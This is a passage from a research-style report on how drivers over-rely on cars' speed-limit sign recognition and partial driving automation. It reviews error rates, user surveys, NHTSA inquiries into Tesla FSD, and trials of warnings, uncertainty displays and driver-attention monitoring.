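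This study cannot settle the question that Johanna.be raised, because it includes only moments when the car was above the limit it had detected. Tesla's researchers would therefore have left out a Tesla doing 44 in a 30 zone while displaying 50. The sample also cannot show how often cars exceed the detected limit. When most drivers on a street are speeding, a car that keeps up with them is speeding too.

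In November RDW approved a stricter setting at Tesla's request. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that FSD in Europe may now exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. But the car applies this margin to whatever limit it is using, even if that limit is wrong. If it uses a limit of 50 in a 30 zone, a 10% margin allows 55, which is 83% over the true limit. The old margin allowed 75, so the change reduces the harm of a wrong limit but doesn't make wrong limits rarer.

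Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. EU member states may vote on its EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

### Relying on the display or on one's own eyes

These error rates make it possible to compare a driver who depends entirely on the display with one who has no display. Let e be the share of changes of limit that the car gets wrong, and c the share that an unaided driver notices. The fully reliant driver has the wrong limit after a share e of the changes, and the unaided driver after a share 1 − c. Full reliance gives the better result when

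e < 1 − c.

In the studies that asked unaided drivers for the limit, 1 − c was between about 20% and 26%. The BMW's e of 9.7% is clearly better, the Tesla's 17.4% is slightly better, and the MG's 25.7% is about as good as having no display. On these figures, a driver who never read a sign and relied on the BMW's display would know the limit more often than a driver without sign recognition.

Over-reliance is still a disadvantage, because a driver who uses the display and also reads the signs can do better than with either alone. That driver gets the wrong limit only when both the car and the driver make an error. If their errors are independent, this happens at a share e × (1 − c) of the changes.

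As with the signs behind hedges, shared causes make the driver a weaker backup. Take c as 75% and suppose that 40 signs in every 1,000 are hidden from both the driver and the car. The BMW then gets 57 of the other 960 changes wrong and the driver misses 210 of them, so the number that both get wrong is

40 + 57 × 210/960 ≈ 52.

| Wrong limits per 1,000 changes | BMW i5 | Tesla Model Y | MG ZS |
|---|---|---|---|
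| Driver without a display | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Driver who relies fully on the display | 97 | 174 | 257 |
| Driver who also reads signs, independent errors | 24 | 44 | 64 |
| Driver who also reads signs, 40 signs hidden from both | 52 | 69 | 87 |

The 40 hidden signs more than double the BMW's remaining errors but increase the MG's by only about a third. As cars improve, the signs they still get wrong may increasingly be ones that people can't read either. If all 97 of the BMW's errors were at signs also hidden from the driver, the driver could not prevent any of them by reading the signs. The calculation also assumes that a driver who sees a sign believes it over the panel.

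The comparison between the first two rows is less reliable than it looks. The values of e and c come from different roads, and a route with many overgrown or badly placed signs would raise both error rates. The drivers who were asked about limits were also more alert than usual, so an ordinary driver may miss more than 250 changes in 1,000, which would favour the display. But a display sometimes introduces an error where no limit has changed, such as the 100 from the bus sticker, which an unaided driver would hardly ever do. An unaided driver who has missed a sign may also realise that they don't know the limit and look for another sign, whereas a driver who relies on the display sees a number and has no reason to look.

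The result also depends on the place. In the 30 zones that Johanna.be tested, e was about 0.9, so a driver who relied on the Tesla's display would have had the wrong limit on about nine stretches out of ten, compared with perhaps one in four for a driver without a display.

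## Surveys, long-term observation and crash investigations

A driver who never reads a sign is an extreme case, and nobody knows how many real drivers come close to it. Surveys, in-car cameras and crash investigations give some idea of how people behave outside experiments. But most of this evidence comes from cars that steer themselves, and hardly any concerns the speed limit display.

### What regular users say

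*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 604 Americans who regularly used partial automation. About 200 used each of General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. All three systems require the driver to supervise throughout, and only Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which it allows on some roads.

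| Share of users who | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Text at least sometimes, system on | 49% | 19% | 44% |
| Text at least sometimes, system off | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes, system on | 54% | 22% | 44% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes, system off | 12% | 10% | 19% |
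| Think texting is safe with the system on | 60% | 14% | 32% |
| Have had to intervene suddenly after unexpected behaviour | 25% | 23% | 48% |

Most of the people who felt comfortable not watching the road had motorways in mind. However, 43% of those with Autopilot, or about 18% of all Autopilot users in the survey, also felt comfortable on slow local roads, where speed limits are low and change often.

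If noticing errors reliably made people more careful, the group that had to intervene most should supervise most closely. Autopilot users were about twice as likely as ProPILOT users to report a sudden intervention, yet more than three times as likely to feel comfortable not watching. This is weak evidence, because the groups differed in other ways. For example, 59% of the Autopilot users had owned their cars for more than two years, compared with 30% of the ProPILOT users, so they had had more time to meet a failure. As IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* points out, most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body that ran the survey.)

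The answers also depend on people's honesty and care. Six percent of the Autopilot users said they at least sometimes slept while driving with the system off, which suggests a few were joking or answering at random. Others may have hidden their texting. The difference between the answers for driving with the system on and off is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because the same people answered both questions.

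Mueller and colleagues describe no questions about speed limit displays, so the survey can't show how many people have stopped reading signs. It does show that many look away for more than a few seconds, long enough to miss a sign. But drivers who have only a speed limit display still have to steer, so they can't look away as freely as Super Cruise users.

### Four weeks in a Volvo

People can say what they usually do, but they may not notice their habits changing. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues filmed 29 drivers in the Boston area who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Drivers could use the car's adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, as they liked. Analysts recorded the share of time on motorways and similar roads that drivers spent on "visual-manual" tasks, such as handling a phone, pressing buttons, eating or grooming.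 A 2021 paper had found that ten of these drivers became more distracted with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks, and the 2024 study added two more groups.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with Pilot Assist on, weeks 1–2 | 8% | 13% | 44% |
| Share of driving time with Pilot Assist on, weeks 3–4 | 6% | 6% | 24% |
| Time on other tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
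| Time on other tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Time on other tasks in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Time on other tasks in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |

In groups A and B, people at first did fewer other tasks with Pilot Assist than without it, and later did more. This may be because new users are wary. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* reports that, in a study of five partially automated cars, beginners paid more attention to the road in their first session than when driving manually.

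This large increase is based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, all ten people in group B together used Pilot Assist for about 0.6 hours. The 24.7% share amounts to about nine minutes, in roughly 26 separate episodes, so a single long episode, such as eating breakfast, could account for much of it. In group A, which used Pilot Assist for about an hour in those weeks, the overall increase in other tasks was not statistically significant, but the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose significantly, from 0.5% to 6.2%.

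Group C used Pilot Assist for nearly 26 hours, and from the start its drivers spent about a third of that time on other tasks. Their training may have encouraged this. The researchers mostly told groups A and B about the system's limits, but emphasised its benefits to group C and demonstrated the system on the road. Volvo had also updated the software between the groups, so the steering assistance cut out less often. With nine drivers, Reagan and colleagues could not separate the effects of the training and the update from differences between the drivers.

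The results for adaptive cruise control are more relevant to speed limits, because it controls only speed, as limit-linked cruise control does. In the last two weeks, the odds of doing another task with cruise control on were 40% lower than in manual driving for group A, twice as high for group B, and about the same for group C, which had by far the most hours with cruise control. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that drivers become less attentive when they hand over only speed control. It also counted tasks rather than glances, so it can't show whether anyone read fewer signs.

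### Drivers who stop using the system

In all three groups, Pilot Assist accounted for a smaller share of the driving in the second half of the study. In a statistical model that accounts for repeated observations of the same drivers, the odds of using either Pilot Assist or adaptive cruise control fell by 10%. Groups A and B used the automation less but did more non-driving tasks while it was on. Perhaps they kept it for stretches of road where it had always worked, or switched it on when they wanted to do something else, such as eat.

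Surveys of regular users leave out people who have given up on a system. Mueller and colleagues surveyed 604 regular users of the three systems and turned away 256 owners who never or almost never used theirs. This suggests that nearly three in ten owners rarely or never used a function that many of them had paid for. Some of the 256 may never have tried it, so they had not necessarily lost trust in it.

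There seems to be no public measurement of how often people switch off ISA in everyday driving, so most claims about it are opinion. Asking drivers whether they have switched it off is a poor substitute, because the system comes back on every time the car starts. Suppose that 60 out of 100 drivers say they have switched it off, but 50 of them did so once and 10 do it on every trip. The survey result would be 60%, although ISA is on for about 90% of trips. A useful figure would count trips or kilometres and distinguish drivers who silence the warning from those who also stop looking at the displayed limit.

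Among people in Mueller and colleagues' survey who had received a reminder to watch the road or hold the wheel, only 18% to 22% said it had annoyed them even somewhat. Between 73% and 82% admitted that they had been doing something else at the time, so most probably recognised that the reminder was justified. A speed warning caused by a misread sign may be much more annoying, because the driver has done nothing wrong, but the survey did not ask about such warnings.

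### How one error rate can produce both reactions

The same error rate can lead some drivers to over-rely on sign recognition and others to stop using it, because drivers respond to the errors they notice. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose two cars each get 100 of 1,000 speed limit changes wrong. In car X, 80 of the wrong limits are too low and 20 are too high, while in car Y, 20 are too low and 80 are too high. If drivers notice 90% of the limits that are too low, because these trigger needless warnings, and 10% of those that are too high, they will notice 74 errors in car X and 26 in car Y.

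| Per 1,000 changes of limit | Car X | Car Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong limits | 100 | 100 |
| Too low, and noticed | 72 | 18 |
| Too high, and noticed | 2 | 8 |
| Error rate as the driver sees it | 7.4% | 2.6% |
| Too high, and not noticed | 18 | 72 |

Car X seems almost three times as unreliable as car Y, so its driver is more likely to switch the system off. Car Y's driver has little to complain about and may stop reading signs, even though car Y shows four times as many limits that are too high and go unnoticed as car X does. Owner satisfaction would be a misleading measure of safety here, because a manufacturer that responded only to complaints would correct the limits that are too low and leave most of those that are too high.

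Two people in the same car can also react differently, because only a driver who still reads signs can tell that a warning is false. If annoyed drivers switch the system off, those who keep using it will tend to be the ones who depend on it rather than the ones best able to catch its errors. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Switching the display off is not obviously safer. Car X's display is right 90% of the time, and a driver who turns it off goes back to missing perhaps 200 to 250 limits in 1,000. A driver who silences the warning but keeps glancing at the displayed limit may be even worse off. False warnings were the main evidence that the display was sometimes wrong, and without them, displayed limits that are too low also become silent errors. The driver could then trust the display more because it no longer makes a sound.

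### Crashes blamed on over-reliance

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit the trailer of a lorry that was crossing the road in daylight, and the Tesla driver died. Neither he nor the car had braked. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and on the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to over-reliance on the automation. In March 2018, a Model X in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane into the end of a concrete barrier, and its driver died. The NTSB concluded that he did not react because he was probably playing a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot.

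Reagan and colleagues reviewed these and similar investigations and wrote that inattention had a major role in several fatal crashes with partial automation. The phone in the Mountain View case matters because it is evidence of inattention other than the crash. Without such evidence, "over-reliance" can become the circular explanation that Dekker and Hollnagel objected to.

Automation can also be on shortly before a crash that has a different cause. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that a driver who ran into a home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. In other cases the main evidence is the word of the driver, who has a reason to blame the car. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that a Tesla drove through a closed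 section of motorway in Fairfield, California, in October 2026 and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The 22-year-old driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

Crash investigations can show that over-reliance can be fatal, but not how common it is. If a system fails silently 1,000 times and drivers catch 995 of the failures, investigators see only the five that drivers missed. They would also see five if the system had failed just ten times and drivers had caught half, even though those drivers would be supervising far less well.

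### Cameras that could not see, and did not say so

In October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating a failure that closely resembles a silent perception error. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras, and in 2021 Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has made them unreliable and to warn the driver. The inquiry is examining whether this software works.

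In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. It had by then identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the software did not detect that the cameras were impaired, or warned the driver only immediately before the impact. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had begun work on an update in June 2024, the day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes had it been installed. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents, and gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others.

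The update would apparently have made no difference in at least six of the nine crashes, which illustrates how hard it is to make a system report its own errors. ISA depends on the same kind of self-check.

The inquiry provides less information about the drivers. NHTSA wrote in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that they "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening. A driver who doesn't know that the cameras are blinded has no particular reason to take over, even if they know that intervening is their responsibility. Not knowing about that responsibility is a separate problem, a misunderstanding of the system from the start. Glare or dust may also have kept the drivers from seeing the vehicle ahead, in which case even an attentive driver might have crashed. A hedge can similarly hide a speed limit sign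 from both the driver and the camera.

NHTSA's questions suggest that over-reliance may also come from what drivers hear about a system. It asked Tesla whether 15 public statements were accurate, including one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A driver who believed Musk's statement might have stopped supervising on the first day, before having much good experience with the system. Theories in which trust grows gradually because errors go unseen would not explain such a case.

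### Red lights, wrong-way signs and school zones

A second inquiry is more relevant to sign reading. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating whether FSD breaks traffic laws, after 58 incidents that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that drove through red lights, entered lanes of oncoming traffic, or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite signs. Some drivers complained that the car had displayed the wrong state of a traffic light, which is much like displaying the wrong speed limit. Some also said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

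Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable error there rather than chance. Tesla has since acted to fix it. The errors in Brussels's 30 km/h zones were also concentrated in one kind of place.

Some of the cars had stopped completely at the red light before driving on. A stop gives the driver good reason to think the car has recognised the light, as slowing did in de Winter and colleagues' simulator. NHTSA is therefore asking whether drivers had enough time and warning to prevent the violations. If they did not, even a fully attentive driver might have failed to prevent them, and it would be wrong to attribute the crash to over-reliance.

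By December 2025 the number of complaints had risen to 62, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). People complain about errors they noticed, so complaints provide little information about silent ones. Crash reports can include errors that the driver never noticed, but only if those errors caused enough damage. Neither source will include a silent error that causes no crash, such as when a car displays 50 in a 30 zone and its driver passes through at 45 without incident.

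As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears not to have closed either inquiry or announced a recall from them. The visibility inquiry is probably closer to a result because it has reached the engineering analysis stage, which is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more deadly crashes in federal records, reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

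One other US case directly concerns speed limits. In October 2026 NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, none of them a crash, and estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition*. These cars have no supervising driver, so the case may show something about how Tesla's software handles school limits, but nothing about over-reliance.

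No known crash investigation has isolated a misread speed limit as the cause, but such an error could easily go unnoticed. If a car displays 50 in a 30 zone and its driver hits a pedestrian at 48, the police will probably record that the driver was speeding. To discover the wrong limit, they would have to recover what the panel showed before the impact and compare it with the sign. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for this kind of detail about each crash: which signs the software detected, whether it identified them correctly, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the car showed the driver. But it asked only about traffic lights, lane markings, and lane-use and wrong-way signs, so the answers may not include any speed limits.

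## Trials of alerts, displays and driver monitoring

Most measures against over-reliance either give the driver more information or check that the driver is paying attention. Researchers have tested many of them, but nearly always with correct speed limits or with steering or braking failures. Applying the results to sign reading therefore means inferring what each measure would do when the limit is wrong.

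### Warnings and notices of a new limit

Speed warnings reduce speeding when the displayed limit is correct. In *Drivers’ response to speed warnings provided by a smart phone app*, Starkey, Charlton and colleagues had 104 people drive 26.4 km of simulated rural road with limits of 100, 80 and 60 km/h. Most had a phone beside the steering wheel that showed the limit. The limit flashed when they exceeded it by at least 4 km/h for three seconds, and some phones also beeped. In the 60 km/h zone, drivers without the app went significantly faster than those with it.

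The effect weakens with time but does not vanish. In a long trial that Starkey and colleagues review, warnings at first cut the time drivers spent speeding by 75%. Speeding later rose to about half its original level, and after three years it was still below the original level.

These trials measure whether drivers obey the displayed limit. Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues (2020) compared several designs of ISA warning in a simulator, and also measured compliance and asked drivers for their opinions. If the displayed limit is too high, a driver can comply with it and still be speeding. The problem is worse in a car that warns only at 10 mph over the displayed limit, because a driver shown 40 in a 30 mph zone gets no warning until 50 mph.

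Warnings may also lead drivers to assume that their speed is acceptable whenever the system is silent. Starkey and colleagues describe an on-road study of a system that warned drivers about unsuitable speeds. Drivers took bends more slowly but turned at junctions too fast, possibly because the system gave no warning there. By contrast, eDriving's *Report finds drivers continue to adapt their speed* describes a simulator study by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, in which drivers with ISA went no faster in fog or congestion than they did without it. But drivers can see fog, whereas they have no visible cue to slow down when both they and the camera have missed a lower limit.

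A carmaker can also have the car play a short sound whenever the displayed limit changes, whatever the car's speed. This would work for only some errors.

| Error | What the panel does | What the driver hears |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misses a sign | Keeps the old limit | Nothing |
| The car keeps a limit that has ended | Keeps the old limit | Nothing |
| The software misreads a number | Shows a wrong new limit | The same notice as for a correct reading |
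| The camera reads a sticker on a bus | Shows a wrong new limit | A notice with no speed limit sign in sight |
| The map overrides a correct reading | Shows the right limit, then a wrong one | Two notices, the second with no sign in sight |

A notice that appears with no sign in sight is a useful clue that the system may have made an error. It might have helped a supervising driver in Brussels when the Tesla's displayed speed limit went from 30 to 50. But the driver would have to be sure there had been no sign, which takes the same attention as reading one.

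American buyers may soon be able to compare cars' speed warnings. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a June draft, describes track tests in which a car passes a 25 or 45 mph sign at speeds from 5 mph to at least 15 mph over the limit. Testers record the display and the sounds, and check that the system comes back on after each restart. They drive in daylight and good weather, with a clean windscreen and standard signs beside a straight road. If they drive towards the sun, it must be at least 15 degrees above the horizon. These conditions rule out many causes of error on Honda's list, so the results can be used to compare warnings but not to measure how often a wrong reading triggers or suppresses them. IIHS has not yet decided how to turn the results into a rating.

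### Signals of doubt

European cars must already show a question mark beside a speed limit they have assumed. Euro NCAP adds a rule for limits that depend on a condition stated on the sign, such as rain. The car must either work out which limit applies and show it, or show the unconditional limit and indicate that a conditional one exists. On a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h, or 80 in the wet, a car that cannot detect rain would show the 120 and mark the other limit. This is sensible because the driver can see whether the road is wet. It fails if the camera reads the 80 but misses the wet-weather plate beneath it, because the car then detects no condition and marks nothing.

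Euro NCAP also tests whether cars detect blocked sensors. In its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), which covers partial automation, testers cover each sensor in turn and repeat the test with half of each camera's view blocked. If they cover a sensor while the system is steering, the system must switch off within two minutes to score points, and it earns more if a visual warning appears within five minutes. A car at 30 km/h travels a kilometre in two minutes. A covered lens is also easier to detect than low sun or thin fog, which are closer to the conditions in NHTSA's visibility inquiry.

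Experiments with automated driving suggest that drivers benefit from being shown when the system is uncertain. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath had people do other tasks in a simulated automated car, and showed one group a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, that group had more time left before a collision. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues studied 59 drivers in simulated snow. Drivers who saw a continuous indication of the car's ability to drive itself took control faster when they needed to.

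Trust was higher with the uncertainty display in the first experiment and lower in the second. Helldin and colleagues also found that people with the display spent more time looking away from the road. That may be acceptable if a display reliably shows when to look up. With traffic signs it could do harm, because a driver who looks up only when the display shows uncertainty will miss the signs that the camera has missed.

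The main weakness of all these signals is that the software assigns high confidence to many wrong limits. A classifier's confidence score reflects how well an image matches a category, not whether the sign applies to the road. The software could therefore have given a very high score to the 100 on the bus in Prague.

Comparing the camera's reading with the map would help more in that case, since a map is unlikely to give a limit of 100 for a street in town. It would not help where both give the same wrong limit. At new roadworks, the two would differ because the camera had read the temporary limit correctly.

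### How many alerts would be false

Disagreements of that kind would produce false alerts, and there could be more of them than true ones. Suppose a car makes 1,000 sign readings and 5% of them are wrong. A detector flags 80% of the wrong readings and 10% of the right ones, which gives

50 × 0.80 = 40 true alerts

950 × 0.10 = 95 false alerts.

Only 40 of the 135 alerts (30%) point to a real error. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of correct readings, but there are 19 times as many correct readings as wrong ones. If the carmaker improves the sign reading without changing the detector, an even smaller share of alerts will point to real errors.

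| Readings that are wrong | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are true | Errors among readings without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 of 830 (2.4%) |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 of 893 (0.2%) |

On Meyer's analysis, drivers' compliance with alerts should rise and fall with the share that are true. If seven alerts in ten are needless, drivers will probably start to ignore them. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* reports that wrong limits already frustrate drivers and undermine their confidence, and alerts about correct limits would add to that. Drivers' reliance on the system when it gives no alert, however, should increase. Without the detector, 95% of readings are right, but with it, 98.8% of readings that trigger no alert are right, so drivers have even less reason to check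 them.

Whether the detector helps depends on how drivers respond. Take the earlier invented costs of 1 unit for a look and 50 for an unnoticed wrong limit, and assume again that a look always reveals the error. A driver who looks at every sign spends 1,000 units. One who looks only after an alert spends 135 on looks and loses 500 to the ten errors without one, a total of 635. If the driver looks after only a share *a* of the alerts, the total is

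135*a* + 50 × (50 − 40*a*) = 2,500 − 1,865*a*.

This is below 1,000 only if *a* is above about 0.80. A careful driver who starts to depend on the detector but ignores half its alerts therefore ends up worse off, at about 1,570 units. A driver who would otherwise never look starts at 2,500 units, so every alert that prompts a look is an improvement.

The calculation also assumes that the driver can still see the sign. European rules allow a car to display the speed limit up to two seconds after it passes the sign. If an alert comes that late, the driver can only watch for the next sign.

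A greyed-out number would annoy drivers less than a chime, so designers could accept more false alerts, but a driver who seldom looks at the panel would also miss it.

### Showing what the car has detected

Another approach is to show drivers what the car has detected and let them spot what is missing. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tried this in a simulator with 48 drivers who owned or knew cars with driver assistance. A simulated head-up display drew information over the view of the road. Twelve drivers saw coloured boxes around detected objects, with yellow for signs and traffic lights, blue for pedestrians and red for vehicles and obstacles. Twelve saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, twelve saw both, and twelve saw neither.

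Each participant went through six silent failures, three with a hazard in plain view and three with one hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Either the box that should have marked the hazard was missing, or the green line ran straight through the hazard. The car gave no takeover request.

Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 failures in the analysis. The type of display had no significant effect on whether they did (χ²(3) = 4.88, p ≈ 0.2). But the odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher when the hazard was in plain view.

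| Compared with no display | Boxes | Planned path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of own awareness | +0.61 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Trust | No significant difference | +15.5 | +20.8 |
| Direct effect on success | 0.01 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Indirect effect on success, through awareness | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

(Awareness ratings ran from 2.3 to 7 and trust ratings from 0 to 91. The last two rows are coefficients from a separate statistical model, in which only the indirect effects were significant.)

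Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped by making drivers more aware, which led to better takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness in a questionnaire after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well report more awareness than someone who has just hit one, and that would produce the same correlation. The lack of an overall effect is not strong evidence that the displays are useless, because with 12 people per display, Wang and colleagues put their chance of detecting a medium-sized effect at only 43%.

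People who saw the planned path trusted the car more than people with no display, although the path led towards a hazard in several of the failures. A carmaker that chose a display by drivers' trust ratings would pick the planned path or the combination, but neither clearly improved takeovers.

None of the six failures involved a traffic sign. To catch a missed speed limit sign, a driver shown boxes like these would have to notice that the sign had no box, which is difficult. But a box around the sticker on a bus would let the driver see immediately why the panel showed an odd 100. The Brussels error would often stay hidden, because the car would have drawn a box around the 30 sign before changing the limit.

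### Asking the driver to confirm

Euro NCAP lets manufacturers choose whether limit-linked cruise control needs the driver's confirmation, and awards the same points either way.

Requiring the driver to confirm a new limit has a clear advantage when the displayed limit is too high. If a car in a 50 zone misreads a sign as 90, it stays at 50 unless the driver agrees to the change, whereas a car that adopts limits automatically speeds up unless the driver intervenes. Confirmation is a disadvantage when the limit drops, because a driver who ignores a correct prompt to change to 30 carries on at 50. A carmaker could have the car adopt lower limits automatically and ask only about higher ones, but the car would then slow down sharply if it wrongly detected a 30 limit on a motorway. Confirmation does not help when the camera misses a sign, because the car does not prompt the driver.

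Drivers may confirm by habit. If 95 offers in 100 are right, a driver who accepts them all without looking will be right 95% of the time. Bainbridge doubted that keeping a log would keep plant operators alert, and tapping a button takes even less thought.

Euro NCAP's timing rules leave drivers little time to check a sign before confirming a new speed limit. A car with partial automation earns extra points if it starts to slow down before its front axle passes the sign for a lower limit. If the driver has to confirm the new limit, testers assume that this happens 1.5 seconds after the car offers it. At 100 km/h, a car travels 42 metres in that time, so the offer has to appear more than 42 metres before the sign. Drivers in the study by Costa and colleagues typically first looked at a sign from 51 metres away. Many would therefore see the offer at about the moment they first looked at the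 sign, or earlier. They could still compare the offer with the sign ahead, but a driver who waits to read the sign properly will confirm too late for the car to start slowing before it, as the extra points require.

Starkey and colleagues came closest to testing confirmation. In two of the four versions of their app, the limit on the phone updated automatically. In the other two, drivers had to read the roadside sign and touch the matching number on the screen. Speed compliance and the number of speeding alerts did not differ significantly between the versions. But the manual versions did not suggest a limit for drivers to accept, and the automatic versions always showed the correct one. A trial of confirmation would need to offer drivers wrong limits after weeks of correct ones.

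### Monitoring where the driver looks

Since July 2026, all new vehicles in the EU have needed a basic system that detects distraction, according to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) sets stricter criteria for its ratings. The car should detect when the driver looks away from the road once for three to four seconds, or repeatedly for shorter periods that add up to ten seconds within half a minute. It should also recognise phone use.

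A driver can miss a sign during a look at a phone that is too short to trigger a warning. At 100 km/h, a car covers 83 metres in three seconds, which can be the whole approach to a sign.

*Using Driver State Detection in Automated Vehicles* (2018), by Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues, reports a simulator test of whether reminders improve supervision. Twenty-four people rode for 40 minutes in a car that steered and kept its speed on a motorway. The researchers promised a bonus for answering 100 trivia questions on a tablet, so most people had a strong reason to look away. One group of eight got a "Look Forward" reminder after about 30 seconds of looking away, and another got none.

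| | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the centre of the road | 15% | 35% |
| Positions of nearby vehicles marked correctly | 73% | 80% |

People who got reminders also drifted less far from the centre of the lane when the automation dropped out on a bend. They put their hands on the wheel and steered sooner, but with such small groups those differences were on the edge of statistical significance. In a third group, drivers who were looking away got an extra message three seconds before the takeover request, with no clear improvement. A loud beeping accompanied each dropout, so the experiment shows that reminders can keep people readier to respond to an alarm, but not that they help people notice an error without one.

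The way the software counted inattention shows how easily a driver can satisfy such a system. A counter rose by 1 for each second that the driver's face pointed more than ten degrees away from the road, and fell by 10 for each second that it pointed forward. The reminder came when the counter passed 30. Someone who looked away for 20 seconds and forward for two, over and over, would never get one, despite looking away for

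20/22 ≈ 91%

of the time. At 65 mph, the car travels about 580 metres in each of those 20-second spells. The software also used only the direction of the face, so a driver who lowered just their eyes to a phone counted as attentive. Euro NCAP now tests separately for such eye movements.

Drivers learn what a monitoring system allows. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people for a month as they got used to Autopilot in a Tesla Model 3. The car used force on the steering wheel as its measure of attention. If it detected no force, it showed a silent message on the central screen for up to about 15 seconds, then added beeps, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

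Between the first week and the fourth, silent reminders that did not escalate rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Lockouts fell from nine to one, although one person accounted for 12 of the month's 16. Drivers had learned to respond before the beeping started, but between reminders they spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more.

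Mueller and colleagues find this partly encouraging, since people who learn a system's rules so quickly could learn stricter ones. But drivers learned the rule the car enforced, which was about the steering wheel. They usually ended a reminder by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee, or by turning a scroll button, none of which required looking up. Euro NCAP no longer gives points for detecting hands by steering force alone.

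Eye-tracking cameras are harder to fool, but they still can't detect whether the driver has read a sign. Luoma found that drivers can look at a sign and be unable to say anything about it moments later. Similarly, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road in the test-track experiments mentioned earlier, but some drivers still hit an object larger than a sign while looking at it.

Monitoring could address the problem more directly if the software compared the driver's gaze with the position of each sign. The car could then repeat a limit aloud when the driver had not looked towards the sign. But it could do so only for signs it had detected, and if it had misread one, it would repeat the wrong limit to a driver who was less able to correct it because they had not looked towards the sign.

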